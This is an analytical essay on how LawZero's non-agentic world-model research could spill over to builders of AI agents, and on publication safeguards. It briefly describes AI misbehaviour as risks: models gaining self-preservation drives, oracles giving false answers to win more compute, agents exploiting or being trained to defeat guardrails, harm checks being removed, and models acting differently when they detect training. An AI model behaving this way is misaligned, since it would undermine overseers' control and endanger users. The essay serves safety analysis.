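# Limiting capability spillover from research on non-agentic world models

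## Non-agentic world models and the fear that they will speed up agents

A world model is a learned model of how things work that a computer uses to predict what follows from given conditions. A neural network that forecasts the weather contains a narrow one. Some AI researchers want to build a very broad one that can answer questions about medicine, computer code or human behaviour, and they want the finished system to have no goals of its own. They call such a system non-agentic, in contrast to an agent, which chooses actions to reach a goal. The best-known programme of this kind is Scientist AI, the work of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that the nonprofit's purpose is to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives.

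The case for the programme starts from how companies train language models. They first train a model to predict the next word in human-written text, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the results of its actions. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. A model that imitates people can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model that learns from reward can learn to seek it in ways its developers did not intend.

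A predictor without goals might avoid both problems. But people who build agents also need good predictions, since an agent usually chooses better actions when it can predict their results more accurately. Research on non-agentic world models could therefore help others build more capable agents sooner.

### Predicting and acting

Bengio uses a climate model as an example. Someone asks it how much the climate will warm, and it returns an estimate. The estimate may lead a government to do something foolish, but nobody built the model to bring about a particular policy, and the estimate does not depend on how the government will use it. An agent, by contrast, has a goal and selects actions that make achieving it more likely.

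LawZero's researchers treat the difference as a matter of degree. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A set of scales has almost no affordances, because it can only display a weight. A chess engine is goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and LawZero hopes to increase intelligence while keeping the other two low.

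They also write that a language model that only matches the distribution of its training text is not goal-directed with respect to that text, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed with surrounding code, instruction training or reinforcement learning. On this account, the model lacks goals because of how developers trained and deployed it. This matters for spillover because a later developer can change both and keep the model's knowledge.

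### How the predictor works

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the fullest account of the design. The predictor takes a statement *y* in ordinary language, together with some context *x*, and returns a number between 0 and 1: the probability that *y* is true given *x*. The number it should return is the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

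where P_0 is the prior (the probabilities before any evidence, which favour shorter explanations) and D_n is a fixed dataset of *n* observations. Computing this exactly is generally intractable, so LawZero wants to train a neural network to approximate it. The researchers call such a predictor "honest" in a narrow sense. Its answers depend on the prior, the data and the limits of the network, and never on what the answers would bring about. An honest predictor can still be wrong.

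The design depends mainly on two choices, and the first concerns the data. Most text records what somebody said, and people lie, guess and repeat each other. LawZero's answer is contextualisation, rewriting the training data so that "someone said X" looks different from "X is true". Bengio called this a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Every record takes one of two forms. A communication act records that a particular source made a statement, with details such as the date and venue. A factual observation describes the world directly, and the design reserves this form for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements.

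Bengio and colleagues use an example from the Flat Earth Society, which claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The contextualised record includes only the fact that this claim appeared on the website in 2025. Whether the Earth accelerates upward becomes a latent variable, which the predictor must estimate because the data do not show it directly. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for each record, one of which must always be that the claim itself is true. A thousand web pages declaring the Earth flat then need not make a flat Earth more probable, because a group of people with a shared false belief explains those pages better and fits the rest of the data.

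Once the network is trained, users put questions in the factual form to ask about the world instead of what a person would say about it. It is not yet clear how well this works for subjects like psychology or politics, where nearly all the data are things people have said or written. Bengio expects the network to learn what the factual form means from proofs and program outputs, and then to extend it to other subjects. Bengio and colleagues present that extension as an assumption for experiments to test.

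The second choice is to require consequence invariance, the condition that training never rewards the predictor for what its predictions cause in the world. Bengio explains the need for it with the older idea of an AI "oracle" that earns reward when its predictions turn out to be right. Such a system could score well by giving false answers now that lead people to supply it with more computing power, or that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Under LawZero's condition, the network learns only from the fixed dataset, and engineers may not choose between saved versions of it based on how each performed after release. They may add records of what happened after release to a larger dataset for a new training run, where those records are treated like any other data.

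The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. A widely trusted election forecast, for example, might decide the election, so that either of two forecasts would come true. To deal with this, the predictor estimates what would happen *if* the system released a given answer. Separate code, called the scaffold, then selects what to release, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

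The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail, a check that estimates the harm an action or answer may cause and blocks it if the estimate reaches a set threshold. For an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm both if the system gives the answer and if it stays silent. The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), where a rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.7. If the increase reaches the threshold, the system withholds the answer. Bengio thinks society should decide where to set the threshold.

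### From guardrail to agent

The word "non-agentic" describes the predictor, but not everything that LawZero plans to build with it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Wiblin, recorded on 16 April 2026, Bengio described a plan that starts with a guardrail and ends with an agent.

The guardrail comes first because it requires the fewest changes from others. AI companies already run monitors over their agents, and they could add LawZero's predictor to those monitors without rebuilding the agents. Bengio also thinks a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent it checks, since it specialises in predicting harm. The quickest way to build one is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which costs far less than training from scratch. LawZero would start from an open-weight model, one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.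 A fine-tuned predictor would lack the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch, but Bengio thinks it would probably be safe enough to use as a guardrail. He also said that LawZero planned to release its contextualisation pipeline in the short term. The July 2026 paper states requirements for contextualisation but does not supply a finished algorithm.

LawZero also wants evidence that its method works. In one planned experiment, it would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In another, it would fine-tune a larger model step by step and measure whether deceptive behaviour falls without a loss of capability.

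Bengio then wants to build an agent, because there is market demand for agents that a predictor that only answers questions does not meet. The agent would use the same predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio wants one network to supply both the policy (the part of an agent that maps a situation to an action) and the guardrail, because a separately trained policy could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He called this the most ambitious part of the programme and said it might take years rather than months. It would also need computing power close to that of the leading companies, which LawZero does not have, so companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay for it.

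Bengio and colleagues' published safety case rests on stated assumptions and addresses only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It excludes misuse by people and the safety of agentic systems built on top of the predictor. The researchers state explicitly that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from making the predictor part of an agent. The accompanying statement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats both exclusions and describes agentic extensions as the direction of the organisation's current research.

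### Capability spillover

Capability spillover occurs when research done for safety speeds up the development of general or agentic AI. The spillover might come from an idea in a paper, a data-processing program, the weights of a trained model, or just the news that a method works, from which competitors can learn where to look.

Spillover differs from misuse of a finished model, in which someone puts the system to a harmful purpose, such as asking how to build a bomb. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI could be misused, and say that access to it will need to be restricted and regulated. Spillover also differs from the predictor itself becoming an agent because training has accidentally given it goals. LawZero uses consequence invariance to address that danger.

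Spillover can occur even if LawZero solves both of those problems. Suppose its predictor never acquires a goal and never answers a dangerous question. A company could still read the research, contextualise its own training data and find that its model reasons better. It could then apply reinforcement learning to that model and sell the result as a stronger agent. LawZero would count adoption of the whole method as a success, but this company would have used the part that raised capability and dropped the part that restricted training.

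This concern matters more if the method works well, because agent builders would have little reason to copy a predictor that was safe but weak. Bengio said he would expect a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power. His two main reasons were that the design makes the system reason in explicit steps that it can check, and that models that capture causes cope better with conditions unlike those in their training data.

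The method also uses the same network architectures and raw data as companies already do, but changes the training objective and the way the data reach the network. Bengio presents this as a practical advantage, because LawZero can borrow whatever the industry discovers about memory or continual learning. Companies should be able to borrow from LawZero about as easily. The training data could even include records of what agents did and what happened next. Bengio says the predictor would learn from these records which actions tend to achieve which goals. That is much of what an agent needs to know. Helping to build smarter AI was also part of the plan from early on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) listed it as one of three main uses for the system, on the grounds that doing the same work with agents would be more dangerous.

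All this is still a forecast by the method's chief advocate. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor would keep the information needed for next-word prediction, using the same architectures, data and computing power as a standard language model, but say they have not verified this by experiment. Wiblin doubted the claim of superior capability because companies would already be investing heavily if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The difference is also hard to measure. LawZero found that a little fine-tuning on anything lowers the benchmark scores of most open-weight models. Bengio thinks this is probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

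The doubt is little comfort to LawZero, though. Its plan needs companies or governments to adopt the method and pay for it at full scale, and Bengio's main argument to them is that they can have safety without losing capability. If he is right, builders of ordinary agents have a reason to use the same ideas. Otherwise there is less to spill over, but also less reason for anyone to adopt the full system, although a guardrail might still sell on reliability alone, in banking for example. Any measure that keeps the research from builders of ordinary agents may also keep it from the companies LawZero is trying to persuade.

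People have proposed four kinds of safeguard. The first is selective publication, in which researchers publish results that mainly help safety and delay, withhold or privately share those that would most help agent builders. The second is control over ownership and access, in which a nonprofit holds the work and licences or restricted services set the terms on which others may use it. The third is to prioritise safety guarantees over predictive power, so that researchers work on showing that a system is safe before they make it stronger. The fourth is rules on deployment, which limit what anyone may do with an agent, regardless of who built it or where the ideas came from.

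## How the research could reach the builders of agents

Builders of agents could use LawZero's work in four ways. They could use the predictor to choose an agent's actions, use it to grade an agent during training, copy the predictor's training method, or apply one of LawZero's findings to a different design. The first two require a working predictor, which LawZero is still developing, but the last two require only papers or code, and the papers are already public.

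### Asking the predictor what to do

Any agent needs a way to choose between actions. Bengio plans to build an agent that chooses by querying the predictor about each action, and other people could do the same.

Suppose a company's website has crashed and a program has to get it running again. The program has three options. It asks the predictor two things about each: whether it would restore the site within an hour, and whether it would permanently destroy customer data. With invented numbers, the answers might be:

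| Option | Probability of success | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart the server | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Go back to yesterday's version | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Rebuild the database | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the program rejects anything with a harm probability above 0.05, it rules out the rebuild and goes back to yesterday's version. If someone deletes the harm check, the program rebuilds the database, with a one in five chance of destroying the data. Both versions use the same predictor, and its answers are equally honest in each. The unchecked program also takes less compute to run, because it sends the predictor three queries instead of six.

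LawZero's guardrail would compare each option's log-odds of harm with those of doing nothing. If doing nothing had a 0.01 probability of harm, yesterday's version would raise the log-odds by 0.70 and the rebuild by 3.21, so a threshold of 1 would lead to the same choice.

The harm check also has to stay separate from the question about success. Bengio's planned agent would estimate the probability of meeting both the user's goal and a safety goal. If success and harm were independent, the rebuild would score 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and yesterday's version 0.55 × 0.98 = 0.54, so a program that maximised the joint score would rebuild the database. Bengio's design also has a guardrail threshold, which is the only protection in this example.

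Anyone who can send questions to the predictor could build an agent using only its answers, without having its weights or knowing how it works. They would have to write a program that asks the questions, carries out the chosen action and reports back what happened. LawZero wants the predictor to keep no memory between questions, but an outside program can store the predictor's earlier outputs and include them, along with new observations, in the next question. Bengio and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that doing so would convert the Scientist AI into an agent, and that a user might do it by accident.

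LawZero's guardrail would refuse some of these questions, but probably not most. In the 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail checks only for a harmful event that the designers named in advance, and advice on repairing a website is unlikely to cause one. The designers could name "someone builds a dangerous agent" as the event, but any single answer would contribute very little to it.

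The program in the example is still a weak agent. Somebody had to supply the three options, and the program looks only one step ahead. If a task takes five steps and each step offers ten options, there are 100,000 possible sequences. At one second per question, scoring them all takes nearly 28 hours, and the harm check doubles that. With ten options per step, a ten-step task has ten billion sequences.

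A builder would need a shortcut, such as having the program keep only the ten most promising partial plans after each step. That takes 10 questions for the first step and 100 for each of the other four, or 410 in total, but the program might discard a good plan that starts badly. Alternatively, the program could get the predictor to estimate the chance of success if the program takes a given option now and carries on as usual afterwards. That takes only 50 questions, but the answer depends on how well the program will choose later, so the predictor has to model the program that is using it.

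Finding the options is harder, because nobody can list every email or piece of code that an office agent might write. The builder needs another model to propose good ones, and an ordinary language model could do this. The 2025 paper also describes how to train a model to propose scientific experiments, since there are too many of these to list as well. Bengio and colleagues would use a GFlowNet, a method that trains a network to sample things in proportion to a reward, and would reward experiments likely to settle which theory is right. If a builder replaced that reward with the probability of achieving a user's goal, the same procedure could train a network to propose actions. This is an inference, but the method places few limits on what the reward can measure.

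Search of this kind already works with narrower predictors. Assran and colleagues at Meta trained one on more than a million hours of video for *V-JEPA 2* (2025), then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model predicts a compressed representation of how a scene will look after a given movement. A separate routine tries many short sequences of movements in the model, keeps those that end closest to a picture of the goal, and tries more like them. With this routine, robot arms picked up and moved objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

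Searching harder also makes a harm check less reliable. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 sequences are dangerous, and the predictor wrongly rates one in every 1,000 of those as safe, so 20 pass the check. If dangerous sequences tend to be the most effective, as the database rebuild was, the program may well pick one of those 20. The 2025 paper similarly warns that asking for action plans can bring back the dangers of reward maximisation even without a formal reward, because a hard goal pushes the search towards loopholes in the safety rules.

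Critics of that paper also questioned whether the distinction between an agent and an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, means much. A system that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the move it grades highest. If engineers ask an oracle what code to put in a robot and always install the answer, they have something close to an agent without having written a feedback loop. The critics thought people might build agents this way without meaning to. They also expected a system that predicts people's behaviour over long periods to learn how people get what they want.

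The main response is that agents and oracles arrive at their outputs differently. Training selects an agent's outputs for their results, so a capable agent may look for another way to get those results if people try to stop it. An oracle that works as intended, like Bengio's climate model, gives the same answer whatever people plan to do about it. This is a good defence of the oracle, but spillover depends on the whole system a company builds around it. A program that takes a goal, compares actions and carries out the best one is an agent even if the part that makes the predictions has no goals.

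In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the criticism that the oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio did not dispute this, and intends to make the conversion himself. He expects his shared network for policy and guardrail to preserve the safety properties, because he can train the policy not to optimise hard where the guardrail is uncertain. But he called the case "hopeless" against a policy that somebody else has trained to defeat the guardrail, because no guardrail is perfect, and he accepted that people could just remove it. His argument therefore applies only to agents that LawZero or a cooperating company trains by his method, and not to agents that a company builds by writing its own program around the predictor.

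### Grading an agent's work

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Scoring is easy when a maths problem has a known answer or a program has tests to pass. It is much harder for a legal brief or a research plan, where developers rely on human raters or another language model, and a confident wrong answer can fool both. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues criticise current training for rewarding answers for how they affect the people who judge them, which can teach a model to flatter.

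An honest predictor might make a better judge. The developer would show it a brief the agent wrote, ask for the probability that every case cited in it is real, and use that number as the score. If four briefs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.45. Training then makes the agent more likely to write as it did in the brief that scored 0.8, and less likely to write as it did in the other three, which scored below average.

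The predictor could also score an agent's individual steps. A task that takes hours may end in a single pass or fail, so the developer cannot tell which of several hundred steps made the difference. If the predictor puts the chance of eventual success at 0.40 before a step and 0.55 after it, the developer can credit that step with 0.15. The credits for all the steps add up to the total change in the predicted chance of success, so the agent cannot gain credit by repeatedly undoing and redoing its work. Agent builders most need a better signal on long tasks, and this use fits the training they already do. It may well be the most valuable of the four routes to agent builders, although nobody can test that until LawZero has a strong predictor.

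None of this would violate consequence invariance, because the predictor's weights stay fixed and it gets no reward for the effects of its scores. But the agent does learn from consequences, so LawZero's safety argument could be correct about the predictor even if the predictor helped to train the kind of system that LawZero exists to replace.

Grading requires far more questions than giving advice. A million attempts of twenty steps each would need 20 million scores, so a company would probably want its own copy of the predictor, from a download or a leak, or a cheaper imitation. It could make an imitation by distillation, which means training another model to reproduce a strong model's answers to many questions. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest distilling a powerful Scientist AI into narrow models for particular sciences. A company could use the same technique to make an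 in-house grader.

The grader would still make mistakes, and the agent would learn to exploit them. Bengio expects to reduce such mistakes by having the predictor estimate the uncertainty of each answer, so that a guardrail can reject uncertain cases. A developer could use the same estimates to ignore uncertain scores during training. LawZero could not easily offer this feature for safer guardrails without also helping developers train stronger agents.

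### Copying the training method

Any company that trains language models could try to train its own predictor without access to LawZero's. It would use LawZero's training objective, data pipeline or both, with its own data and computers.

The parts differ a good deal in how much work they involve, and contextualisation may take fairly little. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would decide how to label a whole source, such as a database of proofs, without having to check each statement. A company could add such labels to its training text and continue with ordinary next-word prediction. It would have to write its own software for this until LawZero releases its pipeline.

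The training objective is harder to copy than the labels. It needs an Explainer and a way to penalise the network when its probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Predictions that average over several proposed explanations also take more computing power than a single pass through a network. A company that copied only the labels would lack this structured reasoning and might get only part of the benefit.

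Leaving out consequence invariance takes no work, because a company can go ahead with the reinforcement learning it had already planned.

Wiblin suggested that a company losing under the current approach would have the most reason to bet on a different one, and Bengio found that plausible. The leaders concentrate on small improvements, so they are less likely to try the full method. But adding source labels to training data is a small change, so they might try only that part.

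AI companies have adopted a safety technique for commercial use before. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, using the rule

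P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to each clip. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn that predicted reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

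OpenAI later applied RLHF to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that raters preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods to train the system, with slight differences in how it collected the data. So there is a documented path from a safety paper to a hugely popular product, and it took about five years. We can only infer how much the safety research sped things up, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have released without it.

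Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that the effect was small. He thought that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well for ChatGPT. He expected other people to develop RLHF once it became valuable enough, and thought that avoiding it would have hidden what the models could do, leading to a more sudden jump later. He also saw the research as a natural early step towards supervising AI on tasks people find hard to judge.

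Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed about imitation. He thought good example dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot said. Earlier chatbots had often failed because they said offensive or embarrassing things in public. If he was right, RLHF helped make ChatGPT possible as a product, and safety researchers share some responsibility for the rush of investment that followed.

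The 2022 experiments support Habryka on the narrower point, because raters preferred models trained with RLHF to models that had only imitated written examples. But a somewhat worse chatbot might still have caused a sensation, and Christiano's claim that others would soon have developed the technique is hard to test. RLHF probably made useful chatbots arrive sooner, but nobody can say with confidence how much sooner.

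Several of the people who developed RLHF worked at OpenAI, which could put the method straight into a product. LawZero has to persuade other organisations to read its papers and act on them, which should slow the spread of its method. But OpenAI used the central idea of RLHF much as its inventors had described it, whereas LawZero's central safety condition is the part of its method that agent builders have most reason to drop.

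### Applying a finding to other designs

Sometimes a company can benefit from research just by learning the result. Suppose LawZero's planned experiments with small models showed that labelling claims by source made a model much better at unfamiliar problems. Developers might then find quite different ways to get the same effect, without access to anything LawZero owns. They would have to do nearly all the engineering themselves, but they would know the effort was worthwhile.

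Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, offers an example. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found components in language models that they called induction heads. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats the name "Ada", an induction head locates the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, found that these heads form during a short period of training, just as models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. The paper presented the work as a contribution to safety, because people can check a system more easily if they understand it.

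The heads belong to a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Other researchers wanted a method that needed less computation. One candidate was the state space model, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, but these models did worse at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues used the finding about induction heads to help work out why. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), they gave several designs a small artificial test. When a special symbol appeared for the second time, the model had to recall what had followed it the first time. Attention got everything right, while an older state space model got only about a third right. They then designed a layer, H3, that could store a particular item and compare it with later ones. H3 also got everything right, and a model that combined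 it with two layers of attention predicted text slightly better than a standard one.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including Bengio, continued this work in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They chose between designs partly by how well each did on similar tests of recall. On passages about 2,000 words or word-pieces long, their model, Hyena, predicted text as well as a standard model but took 20% less computing power to train. Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) simplified the H3 design and included a test based on induction heads. In 2024, AI21 Labs combined Mamba layers with attention in a commercial model, Jamba.

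The citations and the tests show that the finding reached the people designing new architectures within about nine months. They do not show how much time it saved. Fu and colleagues might still have designed H3 if they had not known about induction heads, because they also used a recall test, taken from older research on memory in neural networks, that exposed much the same weakness. The case is good evidence that findings spread quickly, but weaker evidence that this one changed what companies were able to build.

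The finding was able to spread quickly because it led to a simple test that anyone could run on a small model. LawZero's planned comparisons might produce a similar test. A measure of whether a model can tell "many people say X" from "X is true" would be useful for safety, but it would also give other developers a target to design for.

### Whether LawZero is too small to matter

Even if the research can reach agent builders by all four routes, LawZero's contribution might be tiny compared with everything else those builders are doing. In defending RLHF, Christiano argued more generally that safety researchers probably account for a small share of AI progress, because they are a small share of the people in AI and most of them are not trying to speed it up.

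LawZero is small. It launched in 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The nonprofit will use it to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is a large grant for a research group, but Wiblin compared LawZero with organisations that have $100 billion, and C$300 million is less than 0.3% of that.

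A predictor's size matters most when a builder wants to use the predictor itself. A predictor much smaller than the leading models would probably give poor advice to a leading agent. If it were used to grade an agent that was better at the task, the agent would find ways to fool it. For some time, a LawZero predictor is more likely to be useful to builders of weaker agents, or for narrow subjects where it is accurate.

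An organization's small size is much less of an obstacle to the spread of its methods and findings. The 2017 paper on RLHF and the paper on H3 each had six authors, and other people then paid to apply their ideas at scale. LawZero's plan likewise relies on others paying for full-scale training. A demonstration good enough to persuade them would also inform anyone who wanted only part of the method. People who expect LawZero to change the industry cannot dismiss spillover by assuming that everyone will ignore its work.

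A better reason to expect little spillover is that companies are already building world models, often for agents. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, which learns to predict what will happen in a game and then trains its policy on imagined play. Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through for a few minutes. DeepMind has given its own agents goals in such scenes. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded to build world models after leaving Meta, announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion, several times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.

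These companies already know that prediction helps agents, and LawZero is unlikely to add much to their work on robots or games. Their models mostly predict images, scenes and the results of physical movements. LawZero wants to predict whether statements in ordinary language are true, including statements about people, science and computer code, which is closer to what a company selling agents for office work or research needs. The commercial work makes LawZero's general idea less novel but does little to replace contextualisation or the training objective. If those two improve capability as much as Bengio expects, LawZero, though small, will have given agent builders something they did not already have.

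## Deciding what to publish, when and to whom

Selective publication means deciding separately about each part of a research result. A team might publish a proof today, share its training code with two outside groups next month, and keep the settings of its largest training run to itself. This only helps if the people who check safety claims and the people who build agents want different parts of the work, which is partly true for world models.

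The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Before anyone writes the paper or gives a talk, the team lists the parts it could release separately.
2. For each part, it asks what an agent builder could do with it, and how soon that builder would have got there alone.
3. It asks who needs the part to make an AI system safer or to check a claim about safety.
4. It chooses the smallest audience that meets this need.
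5. It sets a date for deciding again, or names an event that would reopen the question, such as another group publishing the same idea.

The team has to start making these decisions early because ideas become public long before papers do. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explained how LawZero would label its training data. The nonprofit released its safety paper seven months later, so a review of the finished paper could not have kept that idea private.

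A team cannot take back published research, so it has reason to withhold any part that nobody urgently needs, which it can still publish later. This argument is weaker for anything that would help companies run their agents more safely now, because the time lost by waiting cannot be recovered either.

### What each part gives away

| Part | Use to an agent builder | Who needs it for safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
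| Theorems | Little, though their conditions hint at how to train | Anyone checking the argument |
| Safety evaluations | Sometimes a target to design for | Anyone testing models |
| Training objective | The core of the method | Anyone checking consequence invariance |
| Data pipeline | The cheapest part of the method to add | Guardrail builders, and anyone checking the labels |
| Code | Saves most of the engineering | Anyone repeating the experiments |
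| Training details | Saves trial and error at large scale | Anyone training the full system |

None of these parts lets an outsider query LawZero's predictor or grade an agent with it. Both require the model itself, and licences and access controls govern its use.

The theorems are the easiest part to release. The main one in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

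probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible untrained predictors are grouped by how much error they make. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both numbers are invented), the share after training would be at most one in a million. Knowing this limit doesn't help improve a model's predictions. But the theorem includes conditions on how to train the network, which anyone who wanted to copy the method would read first.

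Safety evaluations vary more in how much they would help someone build a stronger agent. Bengio said in his 2025 talk that he could not completely rule out that the predictor's hidden statements would drift away from their ordinary meaning, and suggested tests that compare them with how a normal language model understands the same words. A company that trains ordinary agents has no such statements and would get little from the test. In a paper listed on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of open-weight models while the models read a particular sentence. The models could then pick out the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to the concern that a model might notice it is in training and behave differently, but it would help little in building a stronger agent. A general test of whether a model can separate truth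 from popular belief would be riskier to publish.

The training objective is harder to divide. Bengio and colleagues suggest one structure that might keep training from rewarding the predictor for its effects on the world:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

J is the error that training tries to reduce. The J_past term trains the network Q to explain the fixed dataset D_n, and the J_future term trains it to predict later events from those explanations. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") lets the J_future term use the explanations without changing them, so training cannot adjust the network's explanations of the past to favour some future outcome. The researchers have not yet shown that this is enough to satisfy their formal condition.

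An agent builder would mainly want whatever makes J_past work well, and could delete the stop-gradient. LawZero could therefore publish the stop-gradient and withhold the details of how it trains the explanations. But anyone checking the safety claim would need to see both, because the stop-gradient is only useful if nothing gets around it.

LawZero could release the software that rewrites text in its data pipeline, but show the list of sources it accepts as factual only to reviewers. After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked whether an adversary who knew about the method could use it to poison the training data. Bengio pointed to the labels. These should handle a false claim on a website, but not a false record in a database that LawZero trusts, and a public list would show attackers which databases to target.

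Code and training details mostly save other people work. A paper can explain an idea in a page, but a company may still need months of engineering to implement it, and working code would remove most of that work. Training details include the amount of computing used, the settings for each model size, and failed attempts. They are most useful to a company about to spend a lot of money on a large training run, and least useful to one that only wants to buy a guardrail.

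### Choosing an audience

The narrowest audience is the team itself. Keeping results within the team gives the best protection against spillover, and it makes sense while experiments are still running. If the results stay there afterward, nobody outside can catch the team's mistakes or use its work.

The next audience is safety groups that the team trusts, such as university researchers, other nonprofits and government institutes. They could repeat an experiment and are unlikely to turn it into a product, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each person has a 2% chance of passing a secret on within a year, a group of 5 has about a 10% chance of a leak and a group of 25 has about a 40% chance.

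Deciding what to share with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, is difficult because they run the agents that most need a guardrail and are also the best placed to use LawZero's ideas to build stronger agents. A confidentiality agreement can stop a company from passing on documents, but it is much less effective at stopping engineers from using what they remember. An engineer who has learned that source labels improve a model will probably remember it when planning the next training run or when starting work for a competitor.

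Briefing only the leading companies would also add to their lead. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that control over very strong AI should not end up with one or two companies or governments. A public release reaches smaller companies and independent critics at the same time as the leading companies, although the leading companies have far more computing power to exploit it.

The research team should not make these decisions alone. In the same interview, Bengio said that everyone, himself included, wants to feel good about their work, and that organisations tend to develop groupthink. He was explaining why AI companies are too optimistic about their own safety methods, but the same bias could affect a nonprofit deciding whether its favourite idea is safe to publish. The bias could also make a team too secretive, because people who guard a secret may overrate how much anyone else wants it.

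A small panel would make better publication decisions. It would need someone who has built agents, because a safety researcher may not notice which details are commercially valuable. It would also need a safety researcher with no stake in LawZero's success. Frontier developers could give evidence but should not vote, since they would benefit from private access to the research. The panel should record its estimates before each decision so it can later check how accurate they were.

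Even a good panel controls only what its own organisation publishes. If five groups independently discover the same thing, and each has a 20% chance of deciding that publication is harmless, the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Because of it, LawZero would have to talk to other groups working on similar methods before it could expect a finding to stay secret.

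### Estimating the cost

The panel could start with a rough formula for how much a release would speed up agents:

months of agent progress brought forward = chance of use × lead time × share of progress affected.

The chance of use is the probability that agent builders take up the result. Lead time is how long they would have gone without it if the team had withheld it. The share is how much the result adds to their progress in each month of that time.

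The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose LawZero releases a labelling program that has a 50% chance of being used, that somebody else would have written within a year, and that speeds up progress on agents by 5%. The estimate is 0.5 × 12 × 0.05 = 0.3 months, or about nine days. Now suppose LawZero releases a full training method that has the same chance of being used, but that nobody else would have found for three years and that speeds up progress by 50%. The estimate is then 0.5 × 36 × 0.5 = 9 months. The thirtyfold difference comes entirely from the lead time (12 or 36 months) and the share (0.05 or 0.5), which are the hardest inputs to know in advance.

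Averaging the inputs can hide this. If the team thinks the two cases are equally likely, the average lead time is 24 months and the average share is 0.275, which gives an estimate of 3.3 months. The correct expected value is the average of the two results, 0.3 and 9 months, which is 4.65 months. This is higher because the long lead time and the large share occur in the same case. They may not always occur together, because other people look harder for a valuable idea, which can shorten the lead time. Christiano made this point as part of his argument that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF.

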